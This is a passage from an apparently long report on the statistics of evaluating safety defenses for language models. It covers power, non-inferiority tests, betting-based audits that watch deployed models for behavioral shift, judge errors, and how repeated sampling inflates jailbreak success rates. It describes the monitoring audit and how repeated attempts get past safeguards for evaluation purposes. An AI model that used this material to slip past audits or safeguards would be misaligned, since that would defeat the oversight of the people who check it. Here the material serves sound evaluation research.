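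Such reversals are common in the study. The authors' own models give 32 combinations of a defense and a non-target metric, excluding bias query, where the baselines are very low. In 16 of them, the defense significantly raised the metric on at least one base model and significantly lowered it on another (own count from the published labels). For these defenses, *φ* is often at least as important as *μ*. A developer applying one of them to a fourth model should test that model instead of relying on the average.

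A useful summary would therefore report the change on each base model next to the average. With three models, this fits on one line, as in "NPO changed misuse by +35%, −12% and −16%".

### Which comparisons the total leaves out

The main result of CrossRiskEval is that 77.1% of comparisons (128 of 166) showed a significant change. Meng, Cong and colleagues excluded another 26 comparisons because the baseline was at most 0.05 and the score changed by less than 0.05.

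Because the second condition depends on the outcome, the rule can treat two comparisons with the same baseline differently. On Gemma-2-2B-it, for example, the baseline for privacy query is 0.0236. Unbias raised the value to 0.0455, which meets both conditions for exclusion, while Task Vector raised it to 0.2629, which counts as a Conflict.

The rule also favors increases, because a score that starts below 0.05 cannot fall by 0.05, so any decrease from such a baseline is dropped from the total. Five increases from such baselines stay in the total. Two come from fairness or safety defenses on Gemma-2-2B-it, one from NPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and two from PO, one of the released models, on bias query and misuse. The study labels all five as Conflicts.

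Two simple checks show how much the exclusion rule matters (own calculations). The first puts back all 26 excluded comparisons. The share of significant comparisons would then be between 66.7% (128 of 192), if none of the 26 were significant, and 80.2% (154 of 192), if all of them were. The second excludes every comparison with a baseline below 0.05, whatever happened afterward. This leaves 159 comparisons, of which 122 (76.7%) are significant, with 78 increases and 44 decreases. The original totals are 83 increases and 45 decreases, so the choice of rule has little effect on the overall results.

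However, the paper does not seem to apply its rule consistently. Judging by the printed means, it should retain 13 comparisons of privacy defenses on fairness metrics, but it retains 15. One of the extra two appears to be RMU on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where bias query fell from 0.0168 to 0.0126, or from about eight unrefused responses in 475 to six. The paper counts this drop as a Synergy.

A rule based only on the baseline, fixed before anyone runs the defended models, would avoid both problems. An evaluator could also keep all the comparisons and summarize those with low baselines by their absolute change.

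### Are the effects between fairness and privacy asymmetric?

Meng, Cong and colleagues conclude that side effects depend on which risk a defense targets and which is measured. Fairness defenses significantly raised privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, while privacy defenses significantly raised fairness risk in only 5 of 15. The table gives all the combinations for the paper's own models. The paper prints four of the six pairs of increase and decrease counts, and the other figures are calculated here from its totals and exclusion rule.

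| Defense | Metrics | Increases | Decreases | Retained comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 | 17 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 | 15 |

The difference between 14 of 17 and 5 of 15 gives p = 0.01 in Fisher's exact test (own calculation), but the test assumes that all 32 fairness and privacy comparisons are independent, and they are far from it. The 17 comparisons come from six defended models and use nine baselines, most of them twice. The four increases in privacy leakage, for example, rest on only two baselines, one of which is the highly variable score for Gemma-2-2B-it.

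Seven of the 14 increases, including all four for privacy leakage, are also weak, in that they would not be significant if the matched runs were uncorrelated. In the other direction, only one of the five increases is weak in this sense. Without these eight increases, the contrast shrinks to 7 of 17 against 4 of 15 (own calculations).

A claim about fairness defenses and privacy defenses in general has an even smaller sample, with only two defenses of each kind. There are six ways to label two of the four as fairness defenses and the other two as privacy defenses, so even if both fairness defenses raised more risks than both privacy defenses, a two-sided permutation test could not give a p-value below 2/6, or 0.33. With four defenses of each kind, the p-value could be as low as 0.03.

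The comparison also changes both the type of defense and the type of metric, so some of the apparent asymmetry could come from how the metrics respond to any change in the model. Privacy metrics may rise more easily than fairness metrics, whatever the defense. The results for safety defenses suggest this, since privacy metrics rose in 7 of 17 comparisons and fairness metrics in only 2 of 12.

The models released by other developers offer a partial check. Counting every rise in the mean score, significant or not, fairness defenses raised privacy risks in all 10 retained comparisons, and privacy defenses raised fairness risks in 10 of 12 (own count). The second figure is not strong evidence either, because four of the five privacy defenses in this group share one base model, but it is a much higher share than the 5 of 15 in the authors' own models. Fairness defenses tended to raise privacy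 risks in both groups, so that finding is more credible than the claim that privacy defenses have a weaker effect on fairness risks.

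## Planning enough data and showing that a risk has not risen

A non-significant result can mean that a defense left a risk unchanged or that the evaluator had too little data to detect a change. Power is the probability that a test reaches significance when a true change of a given size exists. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, so they expect to miss one such change in five.

The test in the refusal-rate example at the start of the report has less power than that. If the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse truly rises from 30% to 40%, a test with 50 requests per model detects the rise about 18% of the time, and a test with 200 detects it about 56% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 354 requests per model.

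### Sample size for two rates

The required number of prompts follows from the standard error. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true failure rates before and after the defense, and suppose each model is tested on its own random sample of *n* prompts.

1. At the 0.05 threshold, a result is significant when the estimated change is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. The estimates follow a roughly normal distribution around the true change. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, the true change must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it.
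3. The true change must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. The standard error is √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*}. Setting 2.80 times this equal to *p*₂ − *p*₁ and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The table applies this to a 50% relative rise from four baselines. CrossRiskEval retained 166 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.61, which multiplies every sample size by about 2.5. The last column applies when both models answer the same prompts.

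| Failure rate, base → defended | Prompts per model, one test | Prompts per model, 166 tests | Shared prompts, one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 60% | 95 | 240 | 63 |
| 20% → 30% | 290 | 730 | 130 |
| 5% → 7.5% | 1,470 | 3,700 | 560 |
| 1% → 1.5% | 7,750 | 19,600 | 2,820 |

When failures are rare, the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. Detecting a 50% rise takes about 75 failures from the base model, whether they come from 1,470 prompts or 7,750.

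The pattern reverses for a fixed change in percentage points. Detecting a rise of five points takes about 430 prompts per model from a baseline of 5%, but about 1,530 from a baseline of 40%. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the relative or the absolute change matters before choosing the number of prompts.

#### Shared prompts

Giving both models the same prompts lowers the requirement because only the discordant prompts, on which the two verdicts differ, add noise. The formula for paired yes-or-no verdicts is

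*n* = 7.85 × (discordant share − change²) / change².

The last column of the table assumes that the defended model still fails on 80% of the prompts that the base model failed. With a baseline of 5%, both models then fail on 4% of prompts, only the base model on 1%, and only the defended model on 3.5%. The discordant share is 4.5%, so the evaluator needs about 560 prompts instead of two samples of 1,470. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the discordant share would be 11.75% and pairing would not improve precision.

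When graded scores vary equally in both models, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by a fraction equal to the correlation between the two models' scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The evaluator can estimate the correlation or the discordant share from a small pilot, but should plan for a less favorable value than the pilot gives, because small pilots are imprecise.

#### When the test set already exists

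Most evaluators use a benchmark of fixed size, so they can instead calculate the smallest change it could reliably detect. Miller recommends doing this power analysis before running the evaluation. A test has 80% power to detect a change of 2.8 standard errors. In his invented comparison of two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the paired standard error is 2.1 points, so the test would have at least 80% power only for differences of about 6 points or more.

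Do-Not-Answer has 95 stereotype questions, enough to reliably detect only a large increase in risk. If the base model fails on 5% of prompts and each model gets a separate sample of 95, the defended model's true failure rate must reach about 18% before the test has 80% power, so the test would usually miss a doubling to 10%.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can collect 20,000 judged responses to compare a base model with four defended versions on six risk metrics. That makes 30 combinations of model and metric, with up to 666 prompts for each. The table shows the power to detect a rise from 5% to 7.5%, except in the last row, where the rise is from 5% to 10%. The calculations assume the same 80% overlap as before and, except where noted, a Bonferroni correction for all remaining tests.

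| Plan | Prompts per cell | Tests | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 666 | 24 | 49% |
| Cut three of the six metrics | 1,333 | 12 | 93% |
| Cut two of the four defenses | 1,111 | 12 | 86% |
| Keep everything and screen without a correction | 666 | 24 | 86% |
| Keep everything and look only for a doubling | 666 | 24 | 97% |

Cutting metrics frees more prompts than cutting defenses, because the base model still has to answer every prompt when a defense is dropped. Nearly all of the gain from running fewer tests comes from the extra prompts, since going from 24 tests to 12 lowers the critical value only from 3.08 to 2.87 standard errors.

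When cutting metrics, an evaluator can start with those that could not change the decision and those whose baselines are so low that no feasible sample would reveal a moderate rise. A metric for a risk with severe consequences should stay even when its baseline is low. The evaluator can then accept lower precision and state that the test could detect only a doubling or more.

Screening without a correction is the first stage of the two-stage approach described earlier. The 86% figure applies only to that stage, so the evaluator would have to hold back some responses for remeasurement.

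### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low power also distorts the effects a study does find. In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin describe two kinds of error. A type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. A type M (magnitude) error is a significant estimate that is much too large or too small. Gelman and Carlin measure type M error by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

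If a defense truly raises misuse from 20% to 22%, and each model is tested on 400 separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. An estimate must then be at least 5.6 points from zero to be significant, so any significant estimate is at least 2.8 times the size of the true 2-point change.

| Prompts per model | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of significant results | Exaggeration ratio |
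|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 16% | 13.6 points | 6.8 |
| 400 | 11% | 4% | 7.0 points | 3.5 |
| 1,600 | 28% | 0.1% | 3.7 points | 1.9 |
| 6,500 | 80% | almost none | 2.3 points | 1.1 |

Correcting for many tests increases the exaggeration, because an estimate must be larger to pass. With 6,500 prompts and the Bonferroni threshold for 166 tests, the ratio grows from 1.1 to 1.5. The correction still limits false positives, but the sizes of the estimates that pass warrant more skepticism.

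Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to take the assumed true effect from outside information instead of from the noisy estimate they have just obtained. For example, if an evaluator's first study reported a rise of 7 points but the true rise is 2, a follow-up sample sized to detect a 7-point rise will be about twelve times too small.

#### Measuring the largest increase again

Picking the largest of many estimates produces the same distortion, even without a significance threshold. If 166 true changes were all equal and the errors independent, the largest estimate would on average be about 2.7 standard errors above the true value. With a true rise of 2 points and a standard error of 1.4 points, the largest estimate would average nearly 6 points.

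Remeasuring the largest increases, the second stage of the two-stage approach, corrects this exaggeration only if it uses new prompts as well as new seeds. The defended model may by chance do badly on the original prompts, and every rerun on them would repeat that error. Researchers should report only the new estimate for the finding, because averaging it with the first brings back part of the exaggeration.

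Some of CrossRiskEval's increases are so large that selection can explain little of them. DAMA-7B, for example, failed to refuse 98.2% of requests for private information, compared with 43.1% for its base model. Measuring again matters most for increases of a few percentage points.

### Showing that a risk has not risen

Meng, Cong and colleagues call a non-significant result "Inconclusive", which does not mean that the risk stayed the same. For example, Safe Unlearning moved mean privacy leakage on Gemma-2-2B-it from 0.5196 to 0.5202, an RCR of only +0.1%, but the reported standard deviations over five runs are 0.2562 and 0.1057. The 95% interval for the change would extend about 29 percentage points in each direction if the runs were independent, and 19 points even if they were perfectly correlated (own calculations).

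To support a claim of no rise, the evaluator needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the risk *has* risen by a material amount. A non-inferiority test does this. It comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The steps are:

1. Before collecting data, fix a margin, the largest rise that would be acceptable. Here it is 3 percentage points.
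2. Take as the null hypothesis that the true rise is 3 points or more.
3. Calculate *z* = (margin − estimated change) / standard error.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if *z* is above 1.645, the one-sided limit for a 0.05 threshold. This is the same as requiring the upper end of the 90% interval to lie below the margin.

Medical trials usually apply a stricter one-sided threshold of 0.025, which corresponds to the 95% interval.

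An equivalence test checks that the risk has neither risen nor fallen by more than the margin, so the evaluator adds a second one-sided test against a fall of 3 points. Because equivalence requires both tests to succeed, they need no correction for multiplicity. Both succeed when the whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3 points. A large fall in a risk metric is usually welcome, so non-inferiority is enough. Equivalence suits exaggerated safety or other behavior that a developer wants to keep stable.

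In the table, three invented evaluations all estimate a rise of 0.5 points on shared prompts.

| Prompts | Verdicts worse / better | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval (points) | Conclusion with a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 / 10 | 0.83 | −3.3 to +4.3 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 110 / 100 | 0.49 | −0.7 to +1.7 | No material rise |
| 20,000 | 1,100 / 1,000 | 0.03 | +0.1 to +0.9 | A rise, but not a material one |

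An ordinary test shows no significant change in the first two evaluations, but only the second supports the claim that the risk has not materially risen. The third also supports this claim, even though the test shows a significant rise.

At least one result in CrossRiskEval would pass a test that a risk has not risen by more than 3 points. Misuse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 46.75% to 46.97% after RMU. If the runs are independent, the 90% interval for the change is −0.8 to +1.3 points (own calculation), well inside the 3-point margin. The interval reflects only the randomness of generation, so the conclusion applies only to the prompts tested.

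#### Choosing the margin and the sample

The margin should be based on the harm a rise would do and set before the results are known, because an evaluator who has seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. Percentage points are usually the better unit, because they correspond to a number of additional unwanted answers. The same margin won't suit every metric, since a three-point rise may be tolerable for over-refusal of harmless questions but unacceptable for leaked email addresses.

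If the defense truly has no effect, the number of prompts for 80% power is

*n* = 6.18 × variance / margin²,

where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)² and the variance is that of the difference on one prompt. With a failure rate of 5% in both models and separate samples, a margin of 2.5 points takes about 940 prompts per model and a margin of 1 point takes about 5,870. Shared prompts with 80% overlap reduce these to about 200 and 1,240. The numbers grow quickly if the defense has a small harmful effect, since the true change is then closer to the margin.

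A developer may want to claim that none of six non-target risks rose materially. Each of the six tests must pass on its own, so the claim needs no correction for false positives, but this requirement reduces power. If the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing, all six pass only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires each test to have about a 96% chance of passing.

Developers may dislike non-inferiority tests because they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a defense is safe. That burden is also the main argument for using them, since a small, noisy evaluation that would make a defense look free of side effects under an ordinary test proves nothing under a non-inferiority test.

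### Zero unwanted answers

A model that gives no unwanted answers on a test set can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

For 95 prompts the limit is 3.1%. (The two-sided intervals used earlier give slightly higher limits.) Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

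A drop to zero failures is stronger evidence when more prompts were tested. For Beaver-7B, a model with safety training, the bias query score fell from 0.021 to 0.000 and the privacy query score from 0.068 to 0.000, so both have an RCR of −100%. The bias query scores fit 2 failures in 95 prompts before the defense and none after it. The true rate after the defense could still be as high as 3.1%, which is above the measured baseline of 2.1%. The privacy query scores fit 19 failures in 280 prompts before the defense and none after it. A test size of 280 also fits 14 of the 15 scores the study prints for its own models on that metric. Zero failures in 280 prompts gives an upper limit of 1.1%, well below the baseline of 6.8% (own calculations, assuming independent prompts).

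Running the same 95 prompts five times would lower the limit to 3/475, or 0.6%, but only for those prompts.

The problem is harder to notice when both models score zero. Mistral_SU and its base model both score 0.000 on bias queries, and the results table shows a change of 0.00%. The defended model's true rate could have risen from near zero to 3% without producing any failures in the test.

### Checking a model repeatedly

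Developers keep fine-tuning models after release, and an evaluator may want to check the risks after every update. If the model never changes, testing on new data each month at a significance threshold of 0.05 still gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Another form of repeated checking happens within one evaluation. The evaluator collects a batch of answers, tests all the data so far, and stops if the result is significant or collects another batch if it is not. Every look gives chance a new opportunity to cross the threshold, and a false alarm ends the evaluation before later data can correct it. The standard figures, from calculations that Peter Armitage and colleagues published in 1969 for equally spaced looks, are:

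| Looks at the accumulating data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If researchers check for significance an unlimited number of times as data come in, they will eventually get a false positive. Clinical trials solve this by planning the checks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each, for example 0.016 for five checks. That works for a planned evaluation, but not for open-ended monitoring.

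#### Testing by betting

A different method allows any number of looks at the data. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before seeing each new result. The bets must be set so that wealth does not grow on average if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the betting continues. The evaluator can therefore look after every bet and declare a change when wealth reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

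In the earlier example of McNemar's test, 25 verdicts got worse and 5 got better. Suppose the evaluator bets a fifth of the current wealth on each discordant prompt getting worse. Wealth is multiplied by 1.2 after a worse verdict and by 0.8 after a better one, so the multiplier averages 1 if both are equally likely. After all 30 prompts, wealth is 1.2²⁵ × 0.8⁵ = 31, enough to declare a change. This evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.0003 from a test with a fixed sample, because the betting test lets the evaluator stop at any time.

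#### The behavioral-shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply this idea to models that change over time. Their test is meant for developers who watch for side effects during fine-tuning, and for regulators who check through an API (a connection for sending prompts to a model and receiving its answers) whether a deployed model still behaves like the certified one.

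The test sends every prompt to the original and the current model and scores both answers from 0 to 1. Let *b* be the original model's score and *b*′ the current model's score. A small neural network, *φ*, converts each score to a number. The betting score for the prompt is

*S* = [1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)] / e^ε,

where *ε* is the tolerance, the amount of change that the auditor accepts. The procedure is:

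1. Multiply the current wealth by *S*.
2. If wealth has reached 1/0.05 = 20, report a change and stop.
3. Otherwise, retrain *φ* on all the scores so far, so that it gets better at telling the two models apart, and continue with the next prompt or batch.

The network must train only on earlier answers, because a bet placed after seeing the result would not be fair. Its outputs must stay between −*q* and *q* for some *q* below 1/2, which keeps *S* positive.

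The distance between the two models is the largest average value of *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′) that any network of the permitted kind could achieve. If this distance is at most the tolerance *ε*, the numerator of *S* averages at most 1 + *ε*. Since 1 + *ε* is never more than e^ε, *S* averages at most 1 and the bet is fair or unfavorable.

#### Experiments with the audit

In the first experiments, the tolerance was zero. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B chat models on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. They compared every checkpoint with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and toxicity scores from Perspective API. For Llama 3, the test detected a change in even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of the runs, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints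 that had changed more.

To measure false alarms, they compared each of the three original models with itself under different seeds, in 24 runs per model of up to 4,000 prompts each. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also applied an ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, after every batch of 25 prompts. The betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs, and the repeated ordinary test raised four. The case for the betting test rests on the proof, because these runs are too few to demonstrate its advantage by experiment. Even no false alarms in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 12% (own calculation).

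The next experiments used a positive tolerance. The researchers trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks without intending to make it more toxic, but average toxicity rose. They set the lowest tolerance, 0.0038, to the distance between the original Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. At this tolerance, the test flagged all five trained models in all 24 runs. It flagged them less often as the researchers raised the tolerance toward each model's estimated distance. The most toxic model, which was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 that others had deliberately trained to refuse less.

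A test of translation quality set its tolerance to the distance produced by adding examples to the prompt. With a tolerance of 0.0072, the test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Adding examples had a much larger effect on Llama 3 70B, so its tolerance was 0.0604. The test then found no difference between that model and Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher (0.1227 against 0.0792). A tolerance set this way is therefore loosest for the models that are most sensitive to changes in the prompt.

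#### What an alarm or its absence means

An alarm means that the distribution of scores has changed, possibly for the better. The auditor still has to check the direction of the change and estimate its size.

The null hypothesis is that the change in the model is within the tolerance, so a short audit will usually raise no alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the change is within the tolerance. A regulator who wants evidence that a certified model is still safe needs a non-inferiority test, or a betting test with the hypotheses reversed.

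The tolerance is also harder to interpret than a margin in percentage points, because the estimated distance depends on the network and the amount of data used. For two of the altered checkpoints, the estimates kept rising until the researchers had used all the prompts.

When the tolerance is positive, the test can also miss changes that exceed it, because long-run wealth depends on the average *logarithm* of the betting score, which is lower than the average score suggests. Suppose the failure rate rises from 45% to 55%, answers are independent and *q* is 0.4. The distance is 0.08, but the best possible betting strategy gains only about 0.01 per prompt on the logarithmic scale. With any tolerance between those two values, wealth tends to shrink and the test will probably never raise an alarm (own calculation). The limit on false alarms still holds. The proof that the test eventually detects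 every change beyond the tolerance assumes that the network's bets are profitable, which no network could achieve here.

Richter and colleagues note that the audit is not designed to find rare, isolated changes such as backdoors, which affect behavior only when a particular trigger appears. The audit also needs a usable score for the behavior. When they added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

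The audit can monitor several risks at once if the network receives all the scores together and one tolerance applies to the whole set. A separate tolerance for each risk requires parallel tests, for which the paper suggests a Bonferroni correction. With six risks, each test would have to reach a wealth of 120 instead of 20.

An auditor who runs the test after each update should always compare the current model with the original one. If the auditor compares each version only with the previous one, five updates that each raise a risk by 2 points could all pass a margin of 3 points, even though the total rise is 10 points.

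## Checking the metric and the cause behind a significant change

A significance test can show that a score changed by more than chance, but not that the behavior changed or why. The metric may work differently on the defended and undefended models, and any further training might have had the same effect as the defense. An evaluator has to check the metric and the cause separately, because an accurate metric can rise for reasons unrelated to the defense's intended mechanism, and experiments on causes can't correct a metric that is inaccurate on the defended model.

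### How judge errors create a false change

A judge's detection rate is the share of truly unwanted responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. ("Truly unwanted" means unwanted according to people who carefully apply a written definition.) If *p* is the true rate of unwanted responses,

measured rate = detection rate × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*).

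Suppose 10% of the base model's responses are unwanted and the defense doesn't change this rate. The judge detects 90% of unwanted responses from either model. But the defended model writes differently, and this raises the judge's false-positive rate from 2% to 6%.

- Base model: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%
- Defended model: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 14.4%

The measured rate rises by 33% although the true rate is the same. More data makes this false rise more significant. The p-value is about 0.28 with 200 separate prompts per model, about 0.015 with 1,000, and below one in a million with 5,000. Extra prompts and seeds average out a judge's random variation, but not a consistent error like this one.

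A judge with the same error rates for both models can't create a change from nothing, but it shrinks a real one:

measured change = (detection rate − false-positive rate) × true change.

If a scorer flags 90% of unwanted responses and 2% of acceptable ones, a true rise in unwanted responses from 10% to 15% is measured as a rise from 10.8% to 15.2%, a relative increase of 41% instead of 50%. The distortion is worse at low baselines, where a true doubling from 1% to 2% is measured as a 31% increase. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that equal error rates do not give equal bias when the true rates differ, because the errors apply to different numbers of unwanted and acceptable responses. Statisticians have studied this problem, known as misclassification, since at least the 1950s.

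The judge's average accuracy may be the wrong figure for this calculation. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), on successive versions of AI agents, shows that the shrinkage depends on the judge's accuracy on the tasks where the two versions differ. If those are borderline cases on which the judge is less accurate, the measured change will shrink more than the judge's average accuracy suggests.

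### Validating the judge on both models

Developers often publish a judge's accuracy on an earlier model's responses, but that figure may not apply to a defended model. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges validated on one model become less reliable on other models and defenses because the responses are worded differently. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open safety judges on responses in different styles and reported false positives and false negatives separately, and a comparison needs both.

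An evaluator can measure both error rates as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of responses from each model, including responses that the judge did not flag.
2. Mix the samples and hide which model wrote each response.
3. Have at least two people label every response according to the written definition, and settle their disagreements.
4. Calculate the judge's detection rate and false-positive rate for each model.

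Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the example, this gives (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88 = 10% for the base model and (0.144 − 0.06)/0.84 = 10% for the defended model, so the false rise disappears.

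The false rise remains if the evaluator measures the error rates only on the base model and applies them to both. The defended model's corrected rate is then (0.144 − 0.02)/0.88 = 14.1%, a false rise of 41%, which is worse than with no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies differences in judge quality between models as the main risk of shared calibration. Calibrating separately for each model avoids that risk but can still fail if the labeled responses are unlike those in the test.

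Correction also adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates. Suppose the judge labels 2,000 responses from each model and people label another 400 from each, all to different prompts. The table shows the standard error of the change in the example (own calculations).

| Method | Estimated change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without correction | +3.6 | 1.0 |
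| Judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 0 | 2.1 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.1 |
| Judge plus average human–judge difference | 0 | 1.8 |

The last method takes the judge's rate for each model and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in that model's labeled sample. It doesn't use error rates, but the labeled sample must be random. The Rogan-Gladen correction does no better here than ignoring the judge. That correction is more useful when people label a sample with extra unwanted responses, since a random sample of 400 contains only about 40 of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the labeling between unwanted and acceptable responses that shortens the interval.

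The evaluator must also keep the judge's instructions fixed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with 12 differently worded prompts on six models. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. The average range for the six models was 13.4 points, so rewording affected some models much more than others. A comparison between two models may therefore depend on the chosen wording, even when the instructions are fixed.

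#### How wrong would the judge have to be?

CrossRiskEval uses one trained classifier to detect refusals for four of its nine metrics, including misuse. Meng, Cong and colleagues rely on an earlier study's finding that the classifier agrees closely with human judgments. They don't report the classifier's error rates separately for base and defended models.

A reader can still estimate how large a judging error would explain a rise. If the true rate did not change, and the judge labels every response from the base model correctly and misses no unwanted response from the defended one, its false-positive rate on the defended model must equal the rise divided by 1 minus the baseline rate. This is 21% (0.131/0.629) for NPO's effect on misuse in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only 6% for Task Vector's effect on misuse in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the rate rose from 46.8% to 50.1% (own calculations).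 Human labels for a hundred of the defended model's refusals would probably reveal a 21% error rate, but could not reliably distinguish 6% from 2%.

The classifier checks for explicit refusals, so it may count an incoherent answer as misuse. That fits the metric's definition, since the model did not refuse, but the answer doesn't help anyone planning a crime. Unlearning can damage a model's writing, so an evaluator should read a sample of the responses before concluding that the model has become more helpful to criminals.

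### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers often test defenses with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison of two such rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions:

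- **Conceptual coherence.** The quantities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another fails this condition, however many patients take part.
- **Measurement validity.** Each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

#### The number of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one for the judge, while the older method generated only one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds is 98%.

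Chouldechova and colleagues measured how much repetition alone contributes to jailbreak success by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge. A reader without this baseline might have credited most of that 88% to the jailbreak method.

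In a test of a defense, the base and defended models usually get the same number of attempts. That number still affects how large the change looks. Suppose the defense doubles the chance of an unwanted response from 1% to 2% on every request, and the attempts are independent (own calculations):

| Attempts per request | Base model, at least one failure | Defended model, at least one failure | Relative change |
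|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | +100% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | +61% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 99.96% | +2% |

The number of attempts per request can even determine whether a defense appears to help or hurt. For example, a base model might always fail on 20% of requests and never on the others, while a defended model fails 10% of the time on every request. With one attempt per request, the defense cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%. With 50 attempts, it raises the share of requests with at least one failure from 20% to 99.5%.

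Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect when they changed the temperature. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of getting at least one success in 49 responses rose. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success. An evaluator should therefore report both the single-response rate and the rate after repeated attempts, because a user can ask again.

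#### The prompts and the judge

Measurement can be invalid even when both models get the same number of attempts. The 160 "harmful" requests included a question about using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. In the category on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. If a defense made a model more willing to answer questions that the policies allow, the model's risk score would rise even though the model had become more useful.

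The paper also gives an example of how judge errors distort a comparison. Two systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates behind these figures follow from the formula at the start of this section (own calculation). For the system measured at 46%, the judge detects 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. For the system measured at 60%, it detects 90% and miscounts 30%. Both combinations give an accuracy of 80%, so equal accuracy does not show that a judge treats two systems equally.

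A judge can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior specific to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. In the same study, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack method.

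#### From 100% to 50% with a different judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests without modifying them and collected 100 answers to each. They counted the requests with at least one success in four ways:

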